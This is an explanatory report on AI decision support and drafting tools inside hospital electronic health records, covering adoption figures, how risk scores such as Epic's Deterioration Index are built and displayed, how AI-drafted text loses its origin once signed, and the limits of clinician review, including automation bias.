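# Clinical AI inside electronic health records: visibility, labelling and oversight

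## How AI decision support came to run inside the health record

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which doctors and nurses read and write a patient's notes, test results and orders. In most American hospitals, it now also runs artificial intelligence. Some of these tools estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or to return to hospital within a month. Others draft notes. Clinicians see the results on the same screens as the rest of the record, often with little to show that a model produced them, which makes it harder to tell who oversees the tools and how.

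Health records had to become electronic before AI decision support could run inside them, and in the United States that happened fast. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals with a certified EHR rose from 9% in 2008 to 99% in 2024, helped by large federal incentive payments. *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* is the last formal report of this figure from ONC, the federal health IT office. A handful of companies make these systems. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found Epic in 52% of hospitals, Oracle in 20% and Meditech in 16%.

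### From fixed rules to learned models and drafted text

Clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient, long predates the current wave of AI. Its most familiar form is the drug interaction warning. Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The EHR compares the new order with the medication list, finds the pair in a table of known interactions and shows a warning before the order goes through. A person wrote that table entry, anyone can read it, and the doctor knows at once why the warning has appeared. But the rule doesn't cover anything its writers left out. The warning appears even if the doctor has already planned extra blood tests, and after enough warnings like that, people stop reading them.

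Hospitals have also long used risk scores. APACHE, an intensive care score whose second version dates from 1985, assigns points for abnormal measurements, age and chronic illness, and the total corresponds to a risk of death. A machine-learned predictive model does a similar job with more inputs. Its developer gathers the records of past patients with known outcomes, and an algorithm finds the combination of measurements that best separates, for example, patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. The hospital then applies that formula to its current patients. The output is a probability or a score, with no written reason for it. Because it depends on dozens of inputs at once, a doctor cannot trace it to one line in a table, as they can with the warfarin warning.

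Surveys of "predictive AI" count both conventional statistical models and machine-learned ones. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, define it as statistical analysis and machine learning that classify individuals or produce a risk score for them, so the totals would include a hospital with nothing newer than APACHE. Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 52% of hospitals had machine-learned models in the EHR and another 16% had only conventional ones.

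The newest AI features in health records are generative. They use language models like those behind ChatGPT to produce text, whereas predictive models produce a number. They can draft a clinical note from a recording of the visit, which is known as ambient documentation, or use the chart to draft a discharge summary or a reply to a patient's message. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Oracle Health extended its tool in February 2026 to create orders for lab tests, imaging, prescriptions and referrals during the visit, and that Epic released a tool two days later that listens, drafts the note and suggests orders in real time. A tool that suggests a prescription is recommending treatment, even if hospitals bought it to save typing.

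### Measuring whether a predictive model works

Three measures recur in arguments about these models, and an example with invented numbers can illustrate them. A hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and uses a model that alerts staff whenever a patient's score passes a set threshold.

| | Has sepsis | Does not have sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
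| Model does not flag the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

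So a model that sounds good on the first two measures is wrong in seven alerts out of ten. The reason is that healthy patients outnumber sick ones nineteen to one, and a tenth of a large group is still a lot of people. If $p$ is the share of patients with the condition, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

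With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model's positive predictive value rises to 67% in a unit where 200 in 1,000 patients have sepsis and falls to about 7% in a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 do. A hospital therefore learns little from another hospital's positive predictive value until it knows how common the condition is among its own patients.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the model, because a lower threshold catches more of the 50 sick patients but also produces more false alarms. Developers often avoid this choice by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many alerts a nurse will receive on a night shift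 or how many will be false.

### How common these tools are

The latest national figures come from a 2025 survey by the American Hospital Association. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed its data for 2,203 hospitals.

| Share of US hospitals using AI, 2025 | Integrated with the EHR | Not integrated | Either way |
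|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 57% | 57% | 69% |
| Generative | 61% | 68% | 77% |
| Any AI | 66% | 72% | 81% |

Generative AI inside the EHR stood at 31.5% in 2024, so it nearly doubled in a year. (Richwine and colleagues describe the rise as more than a doubling, but that sets the 77% for all generative tools against a 2024 question that covered only tools inside the EHR.)

Predictive AI is harder to track over time because the 2024 and 2025 figures aren't directly comparable. Chang and colleagues reported that 71% of hospitals had it integrated with the EHR in 2024, up from 66% the year before. The lower figure of 57% for 2025 is not a good reason to think that hospitals have been switching models off. The 2024 brief left out hospitals that answered "don't know", and it drew on questions about models "embedded in or launched by" the EHR, whereas the 2025 survey asked separately about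 tools that were integrated and tools that were not.

Ambient documentation was the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, just ahead of predicting inpatients' risks or the course of their condition, at 70%. Some 42% used AI to draft messages to patients, and 41% used it to recommend treatments. Hospitals with at least one use reported, on average, more than nine of the sixteen uses the survey listed.

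These figures come from one person at each hospital, typically the chief information officer. Only 55% of hospitals responded, though the published shares are weighted to correct for non-response. A "yes" can mean one tool in one department. The survey does not measure how many clinicians see a tool's output in a working day, or how many of them know it.

Adoption is also uneven. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI in the EHR, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 90% among hospitals using the market-leading EHR and 50% among the rest. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, a report from the HIMSS health technology conference in March 2026, says that more than 85% of customers of Epic, the market leader, use its AI "in some capacity". That figure comes from Epic and could include customers who use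 the AI very little.

### Why hospitals want AI inside the record

A doctor using a risk model that ran as a separate program would have to leave the chart, log in elsewhere, find the patient again, perhaps retype some lab values, read the score and return to the chart to act on it. On a busy ward she would soon stop using it. A model inside the EHR takes its inputs from the chart and shows its result where she is about to write the order. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, told Becker's Hospital Review that AI outside the EHR is "like having a capable assistant who sits outside the room". He expects tools inside the EHR to bring less switching between tasks, fewer handoffs and more consistency between teams.

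The argument for running these tools inside the record is strong, and it still holds when oversight is taken into account. A prediction can't help a patient if it arrives after the decision or nobody opens it. Some of the newer tools would make little sense outside the record. Epic has one that picks out incidental findings in chest X-ray reports that the radiologist has advised following up, enters them in the patient's record and schedules the appointment. People lose track of such findings, and a tool that catches them could save lives.

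The published evidence of benefit is weaker than the argument for these tools. Epic told the HIMSS audience that clinicians finish discharge summaries 20% to 30% faster with its assistant, and that one Cincinnati hospital using it detected lung cancer early in 69% of cases, against a national average of 46%. Comparing one hospital with the whole country cannot separate the tool's effect from the hospital's other differences. Staff at Providence, a 51-hospital system that prefers tools inside Epic to standalone products, accepted 84% of AI drafts across 14 workflows in the first week after an upgrade, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence’s AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade*. Those are Providence's own numbers, and an acceptance rate measures how often staff kept the drafts, not whether the drafts were right.

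Hospitals that want AI inside the EHR can buy it from an outside company, but they tend to buy it from the EHR's developer. An outside product needs a feed of patient data from the record, a way to put results back in, another contract and, often, another login for staff. A model from the EHR developer usually avoids all of this. Carta Healthcare's survey *92% of Healthcare Leaders Won't Trust AI at Scale Without Deep Clinical* (2026) found that 44% of healthcare leaders said difficulty integrating with the EHR slows adoption, more than named any other factor, though Carta sells products in this market.

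Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2025, 74% had models from their EHR developer, 68% had models from third parties and 55% had built their own. Third parties were the more common source of generative AI, used by 85% of hospitals that had it, compared with 61% for the EHR developer. This is probably because a tool that turns a recorded conversation into text can do much of its work without the chart. EHR developers dominate when a task does depend on the chart. For example, 77% of the hospitals that use AI to draft patient messages get it only from their EHR developer. Richwine and colleagues also found that hospitals with AI from their EHR developer reported about 2.5 more uses than otherwise similar hospitals without it. Easy access may explain the difference, but it may also be that hospitals keen on AI adopt whatever is available.

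Convenience may not be the only reason AI decision support runs inside the record. James Wellman, who runs information technology at a small hospital in upstate New York, thinks EHR companies are reluctant to let rivals into their market, which creates obstacles for a hospital before it can start using an outside product. Everson and colleagues suspect that adoption depends more on a hospital's EHR developer and budget than on its capacity to evaluate what it adopts. J.D. Whitlock, of Dayton Children's in Ohio, says features are arriving faster than many health systems can absorb them.

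### What oversight consists of

The doctor who had to open a separate program at least knew that she was consulting one. Integration removes the chore, and it can remove the knowledge as well. "Human oversight" is a loose phrase, and for tools like these it helps to break it into five abilities:

1. to know that a tool is running;
2. to know what it is for, including which patients it suits and what the user should do with the result;
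3. to check an output against the patient's data or one's own judgement;
4. to override it;
5. to detect that the tool is failing.

A person can have some of these without the others. A doctor can override a suggested order because it is a bad order, without knowing that a model proposed it. But she cannot then allow for weaknesses that she would have remembered had she known where the suggestion came from. Missed alerts are even harder to deal with, as with the ten patients in the table above who have sepsis and no alert. The screen shows no output to check or override, and a nurse who does not know that a model is running, or who knows and trusts it, has no particular reason to look again.

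All five don't have to rest with the same people, either. Only the clinician can check or override an output in time to help the patient, but she is badly placed to notice that a tool is failing. If the model's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%, it will miss 20 cases of sepsis among the 1,000 patients instead of 10. A nurse who looks after 30 of those patients will probably see none of the extra misses, and if she does see one, it will look like bad luck.

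The hospital can see the drop if someone compares alerts with later diagnoses across all its patients. Most hospitals with predictive models say they evaluate at least some of them. The hospital can also keep a list of the tools in use and switch one off for everyone. But a small hospital may have too few cases of a rare condition to tell a failing model from normal monthly variation.

An outside body, such as a regulator or an accreditor, could pool results from many hospitals and require developers to disclose what they know. However, it would learn of problems late and has no control over individual alerts as they appear. The EHR developer does not quite fit any of these roles. It often understands the technical side of the tool best, and Phil Lindemann, Epic's vice president of data and research, told TechTarget that the company expects to spend more effort on tracking and evaluating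 its AI than on building it. Hospitals will benefit if it does, but a company's checks on its own product cannot replace those of an outside body.

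## From patient data to the screen: where the signs of AI are lost

A nurse can check a score only against what she can see, and very little of what goes into it reaches her screen. Epic's Deterioration Index is a good example because hundreds of hospitals use it and several have published how they set it up. It gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the patient will soon need an emergency team or intensive care, or will die. Singh, Valley and colleagues report in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* that Epic developed it on data from three health organisations and had not made its parameters public. The steps from patient data to screen are therefore easier to follow in an invented model.

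### One score, step by step

This example uses an invented patient, formula and numbers. A 75-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia. At 14:00 the hospital's software estimates the probability that she will go to intensive care or die within 24 hours.

Some models run on a timer. The Deterioration Index, for example, runs every 15 minutes. Other models run when a clinician does something on the screen. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a system for running a hospital's own models inside Epic. Its developers tried it at Stanford with twelve models that ran when clinicians clicked certain buttons. The trial was silent, so clinicians triggered the models without seeing the results.

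The software then collects the model's inputs from the record, and it can use only what someone has entered in the right field. If the nurse writes in a note that the patient looks grey, the score stays the same. Researchers face this limit too. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) tested Epic's model in eight Midwestern hospitals. Its definition of deterioration had to exclude calls to the rapid response team, which comes to the bedside when a ward patient gets worse, because the record did not store those calls as separate entries.

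Staff don't take blood samples every 15 minutes, so the software uses the latest value on file, however old. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), which describes how Stanford set up the Deterioration Index, reports that the index also uses the most recent values available. If there is no value, the software in this example fills in a typical one. The patient has never had a blood pH test, so the software uses 7.40, which is normal.

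| Input | Value used at 14:00 | When someone measured it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 75 | – | +0.30 |
| Breaths per minute | 20 | 08:00 today | +0.60 |
| Receiving oxygen | Yes | 12:30 today | +0.90 |
| White cell count (thousands per microlitre) | 14 | 06:00 yesterday | +0.60 |
| Blood pH | 7.40 | Never | 0 |

The contributions come from a formula that the developer has fitted to past patients, in which "oxygen" is 1 for a patient who is receiving it and 0 for anyone else:

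$$z = -5.2 + 0.02(\text{age} - 60) + 0.15(\text{breaths} - 16) + 0.9(\text{oxygen}) + 0.1(\text{white cells} - 8) + 8(7.40 - \text{pH})$$

For this patient, $z = -5.2 + 2.4 = -2.8$. The logistic function turns that total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.8}} \approx 0.057$$

Her estimated risk is 5.7%, or about 1 in 17.

But at 13:50 her nurse counted 28 breaths a minute, and has been too busy with another patient to enter the count. With 28 in place of 20, the estimate would be 17%. If a doctor had also sent a blood sample and it had come back with a pH of 7.30, the estimate would be 31%. The formula works correctly in all three cases. Assuming a normal pH when there is no test is sensible, because doctors tend to order that test for patients who already worry them, but the result doesn't show that the pH was assumed.

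The single number that the formula produces also doesn't show how precise the estimate is. If the developer's data included 100 patients like her, and 6 of them deteriorated, the true risk for such patients could easily be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

The software now writes the result back to the record with the time of the calculation, 14:00, beside it. The breathing rate is six hours old and the white cell count is 32 hours old. Since 08:00, the software has produced 24 results from the same breathing rate, each with a new time. Frequent recalculation is useful when new data arrive, but otherwise it makes old data look recent.

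Clinicians rarely want to read 5.7% in a crowded list, so the developer converts $z$ to a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{z + 6}{8}$$

The patient's score of 40 appears in green, because the display colours scores below 45 green, those from 45 to 64 yellow and higher scores red. Yet she has a 1 in 17 chance of intensive care or death by tomorrow afternoon. The score also rises less steeply than the risk. With the newer breathing rate and the low pH, she would score 65, about one and a half times as high, but her risk would be more than five times as high. People can easily mistake such a score for a percentage. Singh and colleagues compared the Deterioration Index with patients' outcomes and found that it overstated their risk when read as a probability. Byrd and colleagues found the same in their hospitals.

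This hospital has set its alert threshold at 50, so no alert goes out. Once the nurse enters the respiratory rate of 28, the next calculation, at 14:15, will produce a score of 55 and send an alert to the doctor on call. The alert will look to the doctor like a new warning from the computer, but its only new information is what the nurse noticed 25 minutes earlier.

Until then, anyone who opens the patient list sees a green 40 under the heading "Deterioration". Someone who has never read the documentation has to guess what the patient is at risk of and over what period.

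### The same model in different hospitals

Epic lets hospitals set their own thresholds for medium and high risk, and Byrd and colleagues calculated how different choices would have worked for the patients in their study. A threshold of 37.4 would have caught half of the readings that came shortly before a deterioration, but staff would have had to look at 48 flagged readings to find one that was right. At 68.3, one flagged reading in ten would have been right, but the model would have caught only 8% of the readings that came shortly before a deterioration. A hospital could reasonably use the lower setting to decide whom to monitor loosely and the higher one to decide whom to visit now, but not the other way around.

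Even the same threshold doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. Three groups tested the Deterioration Index at thresholds between 65 and 69:

| Patients | Threshold | What counted as a correct flag | Flags that were correct | Deteriorations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Midwestern hospitals | 68.3 | Ventilation, intensive care or death within 12 hours of the reading | 10% | 8% |
| Stanford | 65 | Rapid response call or intensive care 6 to 18 hours later | 20% | 20% |
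| Michigan, COVID-19 patients | 68.8 | Intensive care, ventilation or death at any later time in the stay | 74% | 39% |

Most of the gap comes from how the two studies counted. At Michigan, Singh and colleagues followed patients to the end of their stay, so a flag on Monday was correct if the patient went to intensive care on Friday, and 26% of the hospitalisations included such an event. Byrd and colleagues judged every 15-minute reading by the next 12 hours, and a deterioration followed only 0.7% of those readings. Both methods are legitimate, but a nurse who has heard that a high score is right three times out of four may be working on a ward where it is right one time in ten when each reading is counted separately. According to Byrd and colleagues, Epic reported an AUC of 0.801 when it counted whole hospital stays, and 0.710 after it switched to individual readings in late 2022.

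Hospitals also decide who sees the output and in what form. Asante, a health system in Oregon, showed nurses a message on the Kardex, a summary of each patient's care, and recommended a set of nursing actions for patients above the threshold. To test the model first, the hospitals that Byrd and colleagues studied, and Michigan before and during the first wave of COVID-19, calculated scores for every inpatient but showed them to nobody. This is a sound precaution, but it means a hospital can truthfully say it runs the Deterioration Index even if none of its nurses has ever seen a score.

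In design sessions at Stanford, most clinicians said they wanted to hear only about high-risk patients, so Holdsworth and colleagues hid the scores and flagged patients above the threshold. The researchers also thought that the model, with an AUC of 0.70, was too weak for the difference between a score of 70 and a score of 80 to mean much. Instead of a score, staff read that the patient had a 1 in 5 chance of needing a rapid response team or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours.

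Clinicians can do more with Stanford's message than with the green score of 40, because the message gives an outcome, a period and a frequency based on the hospital's own patients. In one sense it conveys less information than a column of scores, since it is the same for a patient at 66 and a patient at 95.

The approach may also have helped patients. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients just above and just below Stanford's alert threshold, who should otherwise have been similar. They estimated that the alert cut rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), and found no clear effect on deaths. The alert also prompted doctors and nurses to meet and go through a checklist, so any benefit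 cannot be attributed to the wording on the screen alone.

A nurse who moved from Asante to Stanford might not realise she was using the same model, the Epic Deterioration Index. Hospitals even differ on how many variables it uses. Asante reports 17, Stanford 31, and Houston Methodist 16 in its tip sheet for doctors, *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021). The hospitals may have had different versions or counted differently.

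### Five forms of output

A risk score is one of several outputs that a model can show a clinician. Most outputs inside the EHR take one of five forms.

| Form | What triggers it | What the clinician sees | What is missing | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column in a patient list | Usually a timer | A number or colour beside each name | The outcome, the period and the age of the data | Stored scores, and sometimes the time of the last review |
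| Interruptive alert | A score that crosses the threshold | A message, sometimes with advice | Patients just below the threshold | An entry in the alert log |
| Reordered or pre-filled order | A conversation, or the opening of an order screen | An order ready to approve, or a list with some options at the top | The reason for each detail, and the options lower down | An order in the clinician's name |
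| Background list | A timer or a new result | Nothing, or an ordinary appointment | Any sign that a model made a selection | A phone call or a booking, and perhaps a score in a database |
| Drafted text | A recording, or a request for a draft | Fluent prose in a note or message | Which words came from the model, and what it based them on | A note or message in the clinician's name |

A column is easy to ignore, and a doctor may not have it at all. At Houston Methodist, each doctor had to open the patient list settings, search for the score and add the column. A doctor who had never changed those settings could work beside a colleague who relied on the score without knowing it was there. The factors behind the score appeared in a separate report inside the patient's chart. Columns can leave a useful record, though. A staff member at UNC Health (2022) described seeing at a glance when someone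 had last reviewed a patient's score.

Interruptive alerts are harder to miss and have room for more explanation. Stanford sent one to clinicians' phones the first time a patient crossed the threshold, and a banner with the same information appeared when they opened the chart. The alert explained what "high risk" meant, how accurate the model was and what to do next. However, a patient who scores 64, below the threshold, triggers no alert, and at that threshold the model missed four out of five of the events Stanford wanted to catch.

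An alert log should show who received which alerts, but Stanford's did not fully do so. Gallo and colleagues found alerts in the database for patients whose scores had never reached 65. The team that ran the system had tested it with silent alerts, which went to no clinician, and the researchers could not reliably separate these from real alerts. They also could not tell which patients were receiving only comfort care when a score was calculated, and so should have had no alert. Someone investigating a single patient's death two years later may have even more trouble than these researchers, who worked at the hospital that built the alert.

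With orders, the output can look exactly like the clinician's own work. In the simplest case, a model sorts a list of possible tests to put the most likely choice at the top. Every option is still there, and the doctor has no reason to wonder about the sequence. Other tools fill in the order itself. Oracle (2026) says its order-drafting tool completes drafts using the patient's order history, the doctor's favourite orders and the organisation's preferences.

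That probably makes the drafts more convenient, but it also makes them harder to check. Suppose a doctor tells a patient with a bladder infection that she will prescribe an antibiotic. The order appears with a drug, a dose and a course of seven days, but she never mentioned seven days. The software may have taken it from her earlier prescriptions or from a hospital preference set three years ago. If the order does not show the source, she can still judge whether seven days is right for this patient, but she cannot tell whether it reflects her hospital's policy or her own habits.

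Some models affect a patient's care without the treating clinician seeing any output from them. A hospital might use one to pick 200 people with diabetes for regular calls from a nurse. If a patient isn't picked, her doctor never learns that there was a list. Or a scheduling model predicts that a patient will probably miss his 10:20 appointment, and the booking software puts somebody else in the same slot. If both turn up, the doctor sees only that her clinic is running late. Epic's tool for incidental findings on chest X-rays does leave an entry in the record and an appointment, but a doctor could easily assume that a colleague had made both. The hospital's IT staff may be able to find the underlying scores, but only if someone first suspects that a model was involved.

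### How drafted text loses its origin

Text drafted by a model becomes part of the permanent record. Epic's AI Charting drafts notes from the conversation during a visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting* adds that Epic's AI can draft a nurse's end-of-shift note from chart data and turn shorthand into paragraphs. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, it drafts messages that explain test results to patients, and clinicians review and edit them before patients read them.

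A doctor knows where an AI-drafted note came from while the draft is open, but once she has reviewed and signed it, it becomes her note. Suppose a family doctor signs an AI-drafted note on Monday that includes the line "takes ibuprofen most days for knee pain". The patient goes into hospital on Wednesday, and the admitting doctor copies the line into his own note. On Friday a third doctor copies it into the discharge summary. A pharmacist who reads the record the following week finds the same statement in three notes by three doctors and reasonably takes it as well established. But all three notes rely on a language model's version of one conversation. If the patient had said that she *used to* take ibuprofen, nothing in the later notes would lead the pharmacist to check.

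Copying caused this kind of trouble long before AI, but now a model may have written the original passage, and another model may process it next. In August 2026, Oracle added a feature that searches the patient's record and shows the clinician relevant information. If it finds the ibuprofen line, it will be using text that a different tool drafted and a clinician signed.

A doctor who signs a note takes responsibility for every line, whether a secretary typed it or an AI tool drafted it. One can therefore argue that the origin of each line need not be marked. But the signature does little to show what went wrong when a note contains an error, partly because clinicians miss errors in drafts. Suppose a hospital discovers in June that its drafting tool has been changing "used to take" to "takes" since an update in March. It can find the affected notes only if the system has recorded which passages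 came from the tool. A log that technical staff can search would be enough for this, though it would not help the pharmacist reading the note.

### What the 2026 products mark

The tools launched in 2026 make the question more pressing because they produce more of the record and leave less time between draft and signature. Hospitals should not count on any of the three main ones to provide a mark of AI use that stays in the record after signing.

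Oracle's order-drafting feature came first, on 2 February. In its announcement, Oracle says physicians will find the drafts easy to review and approve, but it does not mention any mark showing AI use on the draft or the approved order. In March, Oracle brought its note-drafting to emergency departments and inpatient wards, where the tool combines several conversations and clinical events into a single draft. A reader might want to know whether a statement in the note came from the patient at 09:00 or from the patient's daughter at noon. Since August, doctors have also been able to dictate into their documentation, so one Oracle note can contain sentences a doctor typed, others she spoke and others a model wrote. The draft may not exist for long either. In a statement published by Oracle, a manager at Barts Health in London said clinicians there were signing their notes in real time.

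Epic released AI Charting two days after Oracle's order feature, and seven organisations had adopted it at launch, according to TechTarget's *Navigating the regulatory pitfalls of AI charting*. The tool started in several outpatient specialties and was due to reach home care in April. Healthcare Dive reports that doctors can also restructure a note by voice, for example by asking for current conditions as a bulleted list. These changes make the note look even more like the doctor's own.

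The clearest example of marking in an Epic product is in a different tool, which rewrites text a clinician has already written. University of California's *AI Text Assistant* (2025), a set of instructions for staff, explains that a clinician who hovers over the generated text can see the original in a bubble and restore it with one click. This is a good design because she can compare the two versions without leaving the note, though she can also turn the comparison off. Even if she can see the original while writing, a colleague may not be able to see it after she signs. The design would also be hard to apply to AI Charting, where the draft comes from a conversation and there is no earlier text to show.

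Epic's customers do not all run the same version, so each hospital should check in its own system whether a note signed in AI Charting carries a mark. *Physician SmartUser Charting with AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison training course for doctors, warns that those whose organisations use an older release will probably have features that differ from the ones it teaches.

ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI connected to Epic on 1 September, is easier to recognise as AI. A doctor who opens ChatGPT and asks what has changed since a patient's last visit knows that an AI is answering. According to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), the answer also points to the supporting information in the chart, so she can check it. The company says that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe in its own evaluation, but this figure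 covers the answers as ChatGPT gives them, before anyone reuses them. Some hospitals will be able to put ChatGPT inside the EHR, so clinicians can use it without leaving the chart. Whether they recognise it as AI will then depend more on how the hospital labels that part of the screen.

The connection to Epic is also read-only. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* states that it cannot update records, place orders or message patients, so ChatGPT's text enters the record only if a person puts it there. This helps prevent unnoticed changes, but a doctor can still paste a summary into her note. OpenAI's instructions tell her to review the source record and relevant dates before she relies on a response, but they include no step for marking text that she reuses. The links back to the chart may also be lost when she pastes it.

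## What a clinician can and cannot notice

The usual safeguard against a bad output is for a clinician to review it before acting on it. Clinicians can do this well for a single suggestion, such as a dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys, but they have a much harder time noticing that the tool itself has got worse.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, reports that an outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis model found a positive predictive value of 12%. Suppose a doctor receives 20 such alerts a month, and a change in the hospital's data halves that figure to 6%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real, and no more than a 5% chance of suspecting a change when there is none. The number of alerts she needs is

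$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88} + 0.842\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94}}{0.12 - 0.06}\right)^2 \approx 195$$

where 1.96 and 0.842 are the standard values for a 5% two-sided error and 80% power. At 20 alerts a month, she needs nearly ten months. Any single month tells her little:

| | 12% of alerts correct | 6% of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts expected in a month of 20 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
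| Chance of at most one correct alert in a month | 29% | 66% |
| Correct alerts expected among 195 | 23 | 12 |

Before the drop, more than a quarter of her months already look bad. After it, a third of them still look fine.

Ten months is also optimistic, because it is enough only if she already knows that 12% is normal. If she has to learn that from her own alerts, she needs about 356 before the change and 356 after it, or three years in all. She also has to find out whether each alert was correct, but her patient may have moved to another ward by the time anyone confirms or rules out sepsis. And if she gives antibiotics early and the patient recovers, a correct alert can look like a false one.

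When the model misses a patient, the clinician gets no alert to learn from. Suppose the model starts to miss half of the patients it used to catch, and sends 10 alerts a month instead of 20. If 12% of the alerts are still correct, nothing about them looks wrong. The clinician gets fewer interruptions and may well think the model has improved.

A clinician would notice a crude failure much sooner than a slow decline. If a fault sent her 60 alerts in one night, she would call the IT department before morning. A slow decline is easier to detect if someone pools results from many doctors. Together, 50 doctors with 20 alerts each would produce 195 in about six days.

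### Acting on wrong outputs and trusting silence

A doctor who looks at every output can still give it too much weight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, without adequate checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a doctor approves an unsuitable drug because the software proposed it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine has flagged nothing, as when a nurse would normally go back to a patient who looked unwell but waits until the next round because the score is green. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers observed both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, with automated systems that did not use AI.

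*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. Clinicians who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with the faulty support. The meta-analysis drew on a small body of research on tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs.

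Individual experiments have found much larger effects. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion, because correct suggestions raised the higher figures. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real products, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

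An eye-tracking experiment in the same review is closer to the case of the nurse with the green score. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the lack of a prompt lowered their median sensitivity from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and its test set deliberately contained many AI errors. But missed cases like these deserve more attention than they get, because most patients on a ward have no alert most of the time.

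Doctors may treat advice from people much as they treat advice from AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If that holds generally, telling a doctor that a suggestion came from AI will not alone make her resist a bad one, though it would allow her to remember the tool's known weaknesses.

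AI support makes clinicians better at some tasks. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a clinician can check easily, such as a spot on an image. It may help less when it gives a conclusion, because checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. He calls this a hypothesis, but it fits the tools in the record fairly well. A doctor can check a flagged lung nodule against the radiologist's report in half a minute. To check a deterioration score of 40, she would have to reassess the patient, and the hospital bought the model to help her decide which patients to reassess.

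Reviewers may also get out of practice. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI that points out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. When working without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and this study is the only direct evidence of lost skill that Sánchez found. If the effect is real, though, the clinicians a hospital relies on to catch a tool's errors may be less able to do so after a year of using it.

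### Reviewing drafted messages

Reviewing a drafted message looks easier than judging a mammogram, because the doctor reads a few sentences and compares them with what the patient wrote. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four: one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

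At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four doctors per draft edited the text but left the error in. Hospitals therefore cannot treat an edit as proof of careful review. After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

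The ketoacidosis draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and a doctor who read only the draft could have found nothing obviously wrong with it. To catch the error, doctors had to go back to the parent's message and work out for themselves what might be wrong with the child. Five of the 20 doctors flagged the error.

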